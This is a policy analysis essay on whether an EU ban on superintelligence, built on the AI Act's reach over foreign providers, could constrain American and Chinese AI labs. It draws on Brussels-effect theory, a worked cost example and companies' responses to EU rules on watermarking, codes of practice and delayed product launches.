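# Could an EU ban on superintelligence constrain US and Chinese AI labs?

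## What an EU ban would be, and who wants one

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU because companies want to sell in its market. A familiar example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, which binds foreign companies that handle the personal data of people they serve in the EU. Some large American firms, including Microsoft, extended its main rights to customers everywhere, although no other law required it (the de facto effect). Other governments then passed privacy laws modelled on the GDPR (the de jure effect).

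Superintelligence means AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build it. If the EU banned it, labs in the United States and China might stop trying to build it to keep their European customers. They might instead keep trying and sell Europe a weaker product, or nothing.

The EU has not banned superintelligence, and there appears to be no formal proposal to do so. Any ban would probably build on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

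### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

Under Article 2, whose current wording is reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. "Placing on the market" means first making the system or model available in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. The Act also covers foreign providers and users of an AI system when people in the EU use its output, though that clause does not mention models. So OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou fall under the same rules as Mistral in Paris once they offer a model in the EU.

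Article 5 of the AI Act contains its bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. All nine target particular uses and harms, and none depends on how capable a system is.

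Adding a tenth ban would take a new law. The Commission, the EU's executive, can lengthen the Act's list of high-risk uses by itself, but only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting together, can change Article 5. The Commission explains this in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first of the yearly reviews that the Act requires. To justify a new ban, it looks for a practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and that other EU law doesn't cover. Most member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because the bans had applied only since February 2025. One suggested banning AI made to write malware, but the Commission thought existing law probably covered it.

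The review did not discuss superintelligence. Its method would have made that difficult, because the Commission sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents and set aside those that presented only hypothetical risks. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so there are no incidents involving it, and the case for a ban would have to rest on forecasts and on the misbehaviour of weaker systems.

Legislators do not have to wait for the review, though. They added the ban on intimate images through the AI omnibus, a 2026 law that delayed and simplified parts of the Act, less than eight months after the Commission proposed the omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that they rushed the addition and used the wrong procedure. That may be fair, but the episode suggests that a ban with enough political support could pass quickly.

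The European Commission already has a power over general-purpose models that stops a little short of prohibition. *Article 93*, in the Commission's online text, lets it ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the same text. The ceilings for breaking an Article 5 ban are higher, at €35 million and 7%, according to EdLaw's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion for ignoring a recall and up to €3.5 billion for selling a banned system. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a firm with small European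 sales could owe more than it earns in Europe.

### What the Act leaves out

Almost all of this applies only to products that are on the European market or on their way there. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. The legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, as they explain in *Recital 25* of the Act's preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover any stage of a state programme to build superintelligence as a weapon.

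The exclusion for development is only partial. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on these rules. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that these duties cover a model's whole life, including its development. He adds that signatories to the GPAI Code, the voluntary 2025 code of practice that developers can use to show compliance, are to proceed with developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. On paper this restricts development, but only for models that fall under the Act, which ordinarily means models intended for European customers.

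It is hard to tell whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could keep a stronger model to itself permanently. No provision expressly covers such models, and Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls their coverage an open question. He starts from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union", and concludes that the most plausible reading of the Act covers internal deployment unless the system is used only for scientific research.

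The text also gives reasons to think the Act does not cover models used only inside a company. For general-purpose models, unlike the systems built on them, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97 also lifts the duties on a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that designs next year's commercial model is "essential" in that sense. Even a broad reading of the Act requires some link to the EU. A model used only by staff in California is not in "own use in the Union", so the Act could apply to it only through its outputs, if at all.

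This matters more for superintelligence than for most products. One of the internal uses Pistillo singles out is having AI systems design and train their successors, and many researchers expect superintelligence to be developed this way. A lab doing this could make a lot of progress toward superintelligence without placing anything new on the European market.

### Three forms a ban could take

Talk of "an EU ban" tends to run together rules that would do very different things to a lab in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

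A product ban would prohibit selling or using a superintelligent system in the EU. It would be the easiest to draft, since it could be added to Article 5 with the existing scope and fines. The newest entry there, the ban on intimate images, suggests the likely wording. For providers, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI omnibus, prohibits only marketing the systems or putting them into service, and its preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A superintelligence ban on that pattern would let a lab build the system, use it at home and sell it in every market outside the EU. It might not even stop exports from Europe. EDRi objects that companies may still export AI systems that the Act prohibits inside the EU.

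To ban development inside the EU, legislators would have to override the exclusion for research and development. The ban would then bind Mistral and any research site or data centre that a foreign company runs in the EU. But an American or Chinese lab that trains its models at home would lose little beyond the option of doing that work in Europe, and a European lab determined to continue could leave the EU.

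A conduct condition would bar a company from selling anything in the EU if it builds superintelligence anywhere. The lab would have to weigh its whole European business, including ordinary chatbots and office software, against a single research programme. Of the three, only this rule is aimed at what companies build abroad. Nothing in the AI Act resembles it, because the Act regulates individual systems and models rather than the company as a whole. European officials would also need a definition of "building superintelligence" that they could apply to a training run on another continent, and a way to find out that the run was happening. The Commission's present power to evaluate models might not help, because the model might never be placed on the European market.

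### Who asks for a prohibition

The best-known demand dates from October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, emphasizes the range of supporters, which is unusual. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories,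 including five Nobel laureates. The total later passed 71,000.

The sentence doesn't mention any government, law or treaty, so it is weak evidence of support for an EU ban in particular. Someone could sign it and think that only the US and China can stop development. The signatories also asked for a halt to development, and a product ban of the kind that fits easily into the AI Act would fall well short of that.

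In September 2026 a Portuguese cybersecurity group, Iniciativa CpC, launched a petition to the European Parliament called *Só a Europa tem escala para travar a corrida descontrolada à superinteligência* (2026), "Only Europe has the scale to stop the uncontrolled race to superintelligence". The resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, prompted the petition. Coxon accused both Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. CpC treats such figures as personal opinions and as a warning from inside the industry. It argues that neither the United States nor China will stop alone, because each uses the other as its reason to continue. CpC says the EU is outside this cycle and has both a single market of about 450 million people, which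 no global company can ignore in the long run, and a law that already applies to foreign providers.

This plan relies on the Brussels effect. If a company cannot ignore the European market, there is reason to expect it to adapt what it sells there. CpC wants the same pressure to slow what companies build elsewhere, and this is the step that needs the most proof. CpC cites the AI Act's reach over foreign providers in support, but that reach is mostly over products.

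WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) calls on the Commission, the Parliament and the member states to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them. It also calls for the EU to lead international work towards a pause that would last until governments have drafted a global treaty.

PauseAI, an activist group that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, lobbied members of the European Parliament in February 2026. According to the group's own report, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked them to support a pause in developing superintelligence. He said that the AI Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" of the race to build it. He cited the GDPR as proof that Europe can change global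 practice without American participation, and he pointed to ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced AI chips. The GDPR precedent relies on the Brussels effect, which works only on companies that want to sell in Europe. Withholding ASML's machines would restrict what labs can build even if they don't care about European customers.

Several members were sympathetic. Saskia Bricmont said that political momentum was building towards a moratorium, and Brando Benifei called loss of control a real threat. None of the members PauseAI quotes promised legislation. Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy and research, also took part, but the remarks the report attributes to him are about jobs, not how an EU ban would work.

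Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have gone further and introduced bills. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems, and more than 70 MPs and peers back it, though the government does not (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department has set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Each bill would bind labs in its own country. The American one would forbid OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build superintelligence in the United States, wherever they meant to sell it, with penalties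 of up to 20 years in prison.

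## What theory predicts

The British and American bills would bind labs through the law of the country they work in. The EU cannot bind OpenAI or DeepSeek this way, so a European ban would have to rely on what those companies stand to lose in Europe. Bradford's theory describes when the threat of that loss is enough to change what a company does elsewhere.

### Bradford's five conditions

Marco Almada, a law professor in Madrid, lists her conditions in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). The first is that the European market must be valuable enough for companies to want to sell there. It usually is, and labs would still want to sell their existing chatbots and office software there under a superintelligence ban. But wanting to sell those products in Europe does not mean a lab would be willing to stop developing superintelligence in California.

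The second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. In her *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, Bradford said that Europeans pass digital laws more easily than they enforce them. When the GDPR took effect, the Irish regulator responsible for most of the big American firms had a budget of $9 million, which by her account those firms make every ten minutes. Officials could probably police a ban on sales, because a company can't easily hide a product it sells to the public. A conduct condition would be much harder to police because it depends on what happens inside foreign labs.

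EU rules must also be strict enough that a company that follows them will usually satisfy other countries' laws too. A ban would easily meet this condition, because no country requires companies to build superintelligence.

The fourth condition is that the targets of the rule can't move away, which economists call inelasticity. Almada defines this as regulation hardly altering demand for the product, while the political scientist Ben Crum, in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), defines it as producers having little ability to take their business out of the regulated market. A product ban meets either definition reasonably well, since European customers will stay in Europe, but a ban on development inside the EU meets the condition poorly because labs can train their models elsewhere.

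Finally, the product must be impossible, or too expensive, to split by region. A product ban fails here because labs already sell several models of different strengths side by side and can refuse service based on a customer's country. A lab that had built superintelligence could keep offering Europeans an older model. A conduct condition would close off this option by law, because the lab would lose the European market whichever model it sold there.

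Bradford has grown less confident that the Brussels effect extends to AI. Her 2023 book *Digital Empires* suggested that AI might be its next frontier. In August 2025 she wrote that the effect "could at least partly hold" for AI, in a New York Times essay that the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025). She noted that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing the GPAI Code, partly to streamline their policies around the world. That October she treated it as an open question whether companies would apply the AI Act outside the EU, and said that the effect has little influence in authoritarian countries.

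Bradford's most pessimistic remarks come from an interview with the technology consultancy Sogeti, given after the Commission had proposed loosening its digital rules. She said that the "high-water mark" of Europe's regulatory leadership had passed, because of American hostility and Europe's own worries about competitiveness. She expected some companies to run different versions in different regions, and thought some might leave a market whose rules diverged too far from the rest. She was not discussing superintelligence, but a ban on the technology that several labs exist to build would be a much larger divergence than any she was considering, so her reasoning points towards separate versions or exit. Her May 2026 CV lists a paper in progress on regulating technology giants "in the Shadow of Exit".

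### How a company would choose

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed attempt to apply the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They went through the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act provision by provision and asked how a profit-seeking company would respond. They also studied earlier EU rules on data protection, product liability and product safety for comparison.

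In their model a company facing a new EU rule makes two decisions. It decides whether to stay in Europe and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere too. The alternative is differentiation, with one version for the EU and another for everyone else. A de facto effect occurs only if the company stays and does not differentiate. That happens when:

*profit outside the EU from the compliant version > profit outside the EU from the non-compliant version − cost of maintaining two versions*

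The one-off cost of redesigning the product to meet the EU rule does not affect the comparison, because a company that stays in Europe pays it either way.

Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's conditions to fit this choice. They split market size into the absolute size of the European market, which affects whether a company stays, and its size relative to other markets, which affects whether the company extends the rule to them. They estimated that the EU makes up 15% or more of the global AI market. They also added market structure, reasoning that a few large multinationals can adopt a rule together without any of them falling behind. That would help a superintelligence ban much less than a labelling rule, because a lab that carried on alone would gain so much. They replaced indivisibility with a comparison between the cost of splitting a product and the cost of not splitting it. Splitting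 is expensive when the company has to make the change early in development and then maintain two lines of technology.

On this basis they expected parts of the Act to spread de facto. They thought the most likely parts were the rules for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology, and the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. They thought the effect might extend to general models if compliance meant changing how developers train them. They expected little effect on credit scoring or government systems, which developers tend to build for one country at a time. They also did not expect the effect to reach China easily, because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly operated only in China or already sold separate versions abroad.

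They thought prohibitions were generally unlikely to have a de facto effect, because a prohibition aims to remove a product from the European market and so gives companies no improved version to sell elsewhere. But they allowed that a ban on manipulative techniques might force platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms, and that any ban might make a product more embarrassing to sell in other countries. Such embarrassment could apply to superintelligence, though the labs pursuing it have already put up with much public criticism.

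They thought the requirements for high-risk systems could have a de jure effect, because other governments might copy them, especially in countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to do so, because it had borrowed from EU law before, but they did not expect China to limit the state's own use of AI. They thought it was unclear whether other governments would copy the prohibitions.

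Siegmann and Anderljung's report predates ChatGPT, and the draft they examined banned three uses of AI rather than a level of capability. The report also dealt with rules about products. Their low expectations for prohibitions apply fairly well to a product ban on superintelligence, but they did not consider anything like a conduct condition.

Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), because he thought the effect would depend on how each kind of system works. A medical device manufacturer would rather not run separate production lines, and LinkedIn's owner can hardly isolate its European users because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network. But a developer that builds a new hiring model for each client could easily follow the EU rules only in Europe. He expected chatbot makers to disclose everywhere on the web that their bots are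 machines, since the change is trivial, but he expected the Act's few bans to matter mostly inside the EU.

In this respect, a superintelligent model would resemble the hiring software more than LinkedIn, because a lab could withhold it from France without making it worse for anyone in Japan. Siegmann and Anderljung's point about training is a fair reply to Engler when a rule requires developers to train a model differently, as a safety standard might, but a product ban wouldn't require any change to the model.

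### A worked example

Much depends on the form of the rule, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a lab would give up $100 billion by never building superintelligence, and Europe accounts for 20% of that value. Keeping a separate, weaker version for Europe would cost $500 million. The lab's current European business earns a profit of $5 billion.

Under a product ban, the lab loses 100 if it obeys worldwide. If it builds superintelligence and sells Europe a weaker version, it loses the European share of the value, 20, plus 0.5 for the extra version. If it leaves Europe, it loses the same 20 plus its present profit of 5 there. A conduct condition removes the option of selling Europe a weaker version. The last column shows a rule that costs 0.01 to follow worldwide, such as a label on chatbots.

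| What the lab does | Product ban | Conduct condition | Cheap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys worldwide | 100 | 100 | **0.01** |
| Sells a separate version in Europe | **20.5** | unavailable | 0.502 |
| Leaves Europe | 25 | **25** | 5 |

The lab picks the option with the smallest loss in each column, shown in bold. It differentiates under the product ban by offering a separate EU version, and it leaves the EU market under the conduct condition. It follows the cheap rule everywhere because making a second version would cost about fifty times as much as obeying.

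According to Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026), nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. This finding challenges sceptics of the Brussels effect, though the last column may help to explain it. Some of these companies may well have changed how they work. But citing a law costs very little, so the finding is weak evidence about how they would treat one that is expensive to follow.

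The same caution applies to stories of companies that threatened to defy a foreign law and then gave in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) describes how a French court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to remove Nazi memorabilia from its site. Yahoo's founder called the demand naive, but the company complied once it faced large fines. Yahoo lost only a few auctions by complying, whereas a ban on superintelligence would target the labs' main project.

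Only large changes in the figures would reverse the results for superintelligence. A lab would do better to obey worldwide than to differentiate only if the value of superintelligence outside Europe, here 80, were less than the cost of a separate version, here 0.5. Obeying worldwide would be better than leaving only if that value were less than the lab's present European profit, here 5. With the other figures fixed, a conduct condition would therefore work if Europe's share of the value rose above 95%, or if the lab's European profit rose above 80.

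The most realistic of the three cases in which a conduct condition would work is that the lab values superintelligence at less than 6.25. A lab that gave itself a 5% chance of winning the prize of 100 would value the attempt at about 5. It would lose 5 by obeying and 6 by leaving Europe, so it would obey. Under a product ban, the same lab would continue its attempt, because it would lose only 1.5 by selling Europe a weaker version. A conduct condition might therefore deter a large software company with a sideline in superintelligence research but have little effect on a lab founded to build superintelligence. It might have even less effect on a Chinese lab that gives its models away, since such a lab may earn almost nothing in Europe.

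Other countries could change the result by joining. Suppose a group of countries that accounted for 60% of the value of superintelligence and 45 of the lab's present profit imposed the conduct condition together. Leaving all of their markets would cost the lab 105, so it would do better to stop. If the same group imposed only a product ban, the lab could still differentiate at a cost of 60.5.

This reasoning leaves out rivals and enforcement. A lab that expects a competitor to build superintelligence anyway may fear losing its existing customers too, which makes obeying the ban more expensive. If a lab expects to escape detection, it can build superintelligence in secret and keep its European profit.

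### The cosmetics precedent

The EU already has a rule that depends on how companies make a product. Since March 2013, its cosmetics law has banned the sale of cosmetics if companies newly test them or their ingredients on animals to meet the law's safety requirements, wherever in the world the testing takes place. A shampoo tested on rabbits may be identical to one that wasn't, so the rule concerns conduct. The ban is based on the EU's power to regulate the single market. According to *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024), the AI Act rests on the same power, so a condition on how companies develop AI would have at least a starting point in EU law.

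The cosmetics ban, however, still allowed companies to sell both in Europe and in countries that required animal testing. Until 2021 China generally required animal tests on imported cosmetics, and brands such as L'Oréal and Estée Lauder sold in both markets. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company tests an ingredient on animals in order to sell it in another country, the ban applies if the company uses the results to prove that its product is safe for Europe. So even though the ban was a rule about conduct, a company could treat the two markets differently by meeting China's requirements and relying on other evidence in its European safety file.

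A superintelligence rule that followed this pattern would bar products a company developed using superintelligence. A lab could still build superintelligence if it didn't use it to develop anything it sold in Europe, so the rule would not be a true conduct condition. Complying would still cost the lab more than withholding a single model, especially if it used superintelligence to write most of its software.

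Cosmetics companies could also comply fairly cheaply, by using ingredients with an existing safety record or testing new ones on cell cultures and reconstructed skin. A lab that wants to build superintelligence has no comparable substitute.

### Whether other governments would join

In Bradford's theory, EU rules can spread from companies to governments. Firms that already follow a European rule everywhere want their domestic rivals to bear the same cost, so they lobby for a similar law at home. Siegmann and Anderljung found that this had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. Such lobbying probably wouldn't spread a product ban on superintelligence. If labs comply only in Europe, none of them bears the cost elsewhere, so none has a reason to ask the US or Chinese government to impose it on the others.

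Governments might copy the EU for other reasons, and Almada and Radu expect the AI Act to spread. They object that countries that copy it would import weak protection for fundamental rights. The Act follows product-safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, and this suits faulty machines better than violations of people's rights. Almada and Radu do not discuss superintelligence, but a similar problem would arise there. A government that copied the AI Act with a product ban added would also copy the Act's exclusion for research and development, so its own labs could keep developing superintelligence.

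Crum doubts that the EU will set the world's standard. He sees it as one of several governments experimenting under uncertainty, each watching the others and borrowing what seems to work. He argues that AI differs from earlier digital technology because its risks are much less well understood and because a few large companies may not end up dominating its market. He also thinks that companies need regulation to make customers trust their products, which is a reason to expect some European rules to spread beyond Europe. A superintelligence ban seems unlikely to benefit from governments learning from each other in this way, because if it worked, other governments would see its drawbacks for Europe more clearly than the disaster it had prevented.

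Lawmakers elsewhere would also notice if Europe changed its mind. *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), from the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, points out that they have sometimes cited EU law to rebut claims that regulation is impossible or would kill the industry. Since the AI omnibus, opponents of regulation can answer that Europe tried it and regretted it.

In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, the Stanford researcher Charles Mok says he thinks the world has changed in ways that weaken the Brussels effect for AI. He describes the effect as passive because it relies on foreign companies choosing to submit to European rules. The United States and China now use subsidies and export controls to compete over AI, and many other countries want their own models. The lab in the worked example decides alone, but a real lab's government might be willing to cover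 its European losses or punish it for obeying a ban.

Mok still thinks the European market is attractive, partly because it is more open than China's. He wants the EU to use active diplomacy as well as its market's appeal, an approach he calls a "Brussels Agenda". Diplomacy for a superintelligence ban would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments, since a coalition without them would leave American and Chinese labs free to build superintelligence and sell it at home.

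## How companies have behaved under EU rules

The worked example implies that companies will follow EU rules worldwide when compliance is cheap and only in Europe when it is expensive. They have mostly done this since 2023, although OpenAI has followed even one cheap rule only in Europe.

### Marking AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, responded by watermarking the text its new models generate for users in every country. No other law seems to have required it to do so. A similar California law took effect the same week, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that it doesn't cover text.

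The watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. When "overcast" and "grey" would fit a sentence equally well, a random number normally determines which one Claude writes. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, and anyone with the key can later check how well a text fits the pattern. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), this has no practical effect on the quality of the text. The price also stays the same, because the model produces no extra text.

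The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* treats the decision as another example of European rules shaping products far outside Europe. It does look like a de facto effect, but the rule costs very little to follow, much like the chatbot label in the worked example. Anthropic said that it had no "durable way to scope it by region" yet and would keep evaluating other approaches. It did not say that it wanted everyone to benefit from the European rule. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still promised worldwide marking. By then the company had added watermarks to many older models, which had to comply by 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

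Some critics doubt that Anthropic had no alternative. Mike Masnick of Techdirt finds the explanation hard to believe because websites routinely change what they show by country. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka adds that a company applies this kind of watermark while the model is writing, so it would not need to train a second model for Europe. Someone replied to him that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up, and that the Act also applies when people in the EU use the output. If that reply is right, Anthropic is marking text in California because EU law may require it, which makes the case weaker evidence for the Brussels effect than it first appears.

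OpenAI evidently interpreted its duties differently. Both companies had signed the Transparency Code, the voluntary 2026 code of practice on marking AI-generated content. About 190 organisations signed it, 82 of them for the part on marking. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* noted that OpenAI was mainly marking images and audio. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a text watermark in response to the AI Act. The watermark covers eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but only in the EU.

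The watermark is off by default for developers who build on OpenAI's models, but they can switch it on in any country. OpenAI said that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and that starting in one region would let it learn from real use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). It has not said whether the watermark will ever become the default worldwide (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

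Google is a poor test of the Act's influence. It has built its own text watermark, SynthID, into Gemini, as InfoQ (2026) reports, but it published the method in 2024 and had already tried it on some of Gemini's traffic by then. That was two years before the duty applied, so the Act can hardly be the only reason Google marks text. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the part of the code on marking, according to GeekWire, but their signatures don't show whether they will mark text only in Europe or everywhere.

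Anthropic may not keep applying its watermark worldwide. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark also marks text that Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that light corrections usually leave too little of a pattern to detect. But Masnick reports that many people are upset about the watermark. Annoyed customers outside Europe give Anthropic a commercial reason to develop a way to turn it off by region, which the company says it doesn't have.

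Of the two choices, OpenAI's is the better guide to how companies would respond to a superintelligence ban. OpenAI was willing to treat Europeans separately to avoid watermarking everyone else's text, even though watermarking it would have been a small burden. It would have a far stronger reason to treat Europeans separately under a product ban, because otherwise it would have to give up superintelligence.

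### Who signed the GPAI Code

The GPAI Code, published in July 2025, is closer to the subject of a ban because one of its three chapters deals with severe risks from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. All the leading American labs that signed in 2025 were still on the list.

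OpenAI says it signed the EU code of practice because clear, workable rules give companies the certainty to keep building. There were also more practical reasons to sign. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and the European Commission says a company that does not sign must prove its compliance some other way.

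xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. In its statement, quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supports AI safety. It called the rest of the code "overreach", as TechInformed reports, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet (2025) reported. He complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. He also predicted, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the code would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe. Meta nevertheless kept selling in Europe, and a year later it signed the Transparency Code, so it seems to judge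 each European code by the burden it would impose.

The signatures are limited evidence that companies will comply, because signing carried little risk for the first year. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In March 2026 an EU official complained that the larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act requires. Some smaller companies had been more forthcoming, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

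The code's safety chapter applies before a model goes on sale. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must consider the risk of humans losing control of the model, which is the main fear about superintelligence. Using a model could include a lab's use of its own model, but the code can't settle whether the AI Act itself covers a model that never leaves the company.

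This is the best evidence that American labs will accept European rules about how they develop AI. A lab normally trains one model for all its customers, so a safety test it runs to meet EU rules also benefits American users. But the labs had their own reasons to run such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The code also lets each company judge which risks are acceptable, which is very different from an outside authority ordering it to stop.

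Some companies also want an exception to the rules when they are racing competitors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that participants at a July 2026 meeting of signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let a company consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors had begun to do so. The Commission's AI Office replied that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A lab that wants this exception from a voluntary code would want it even more from a ban, and a European ban could not guarantee that the lab's rivals in other countries had stopped.

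### Products that came late or not at all

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that global firms will adopt the AI Act as their standard because separate systems of governance for each market are complex and risky. It concedes that some American firms have made versions of their products just for Europe. Companies have also kept AI products out of Europe for a while. In the best-known cases, the companies or the regulators involved mainly cited data protection or competition law.

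| Product | Main EU law at issue | What happened in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard (2023) | GDPR | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch |
| Meta's AI assistant (2024) | GDPR | A text-only version arrived in March 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models (2024) | GDPR | The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded people and companies based in the EU |
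| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone (2024) | Digital Markets Act | Arrived at the end of March 2025, about five months after its American launch |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods (2025) | Digital Markets Act | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late |

In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The following month Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. It kept offering its text-only models there. The licence for the multimodal models let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built with them, so the restriction affected European developers more than the European public.

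Apple even treated its own devices differently within the EU. It released Apple Intelligence to Europeans on the Mac in October 2024 but delayed it on the iPhone. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals, and said that opening its systems in this way could weaken its users' privacy and security. The EU had applied the law to the iPhone and iPad but not to the Mac.

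None of these disputes made the companies change what they built or sold in the United States. Meta kept training its models, and Apple launched its features on schedule. The cost comparison implies a similar outcome for a product ban.

Most of the products did eventually arrive, however, which suggests that companies find it costly to stay out of Europe. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. A conduct condition would rely on that reluctance to leave. But these companies could return by adjusting a product or waiting for a regulator to be satisfied, whereas a lab facing a conduct condition would have to give up its research.

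In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can draw on users' medical records, but did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole reason, because it doesn't apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Labs might also withhold their strongest models from everyone. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones ("Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release"). According to the report, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety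 requirements could slow its releases.

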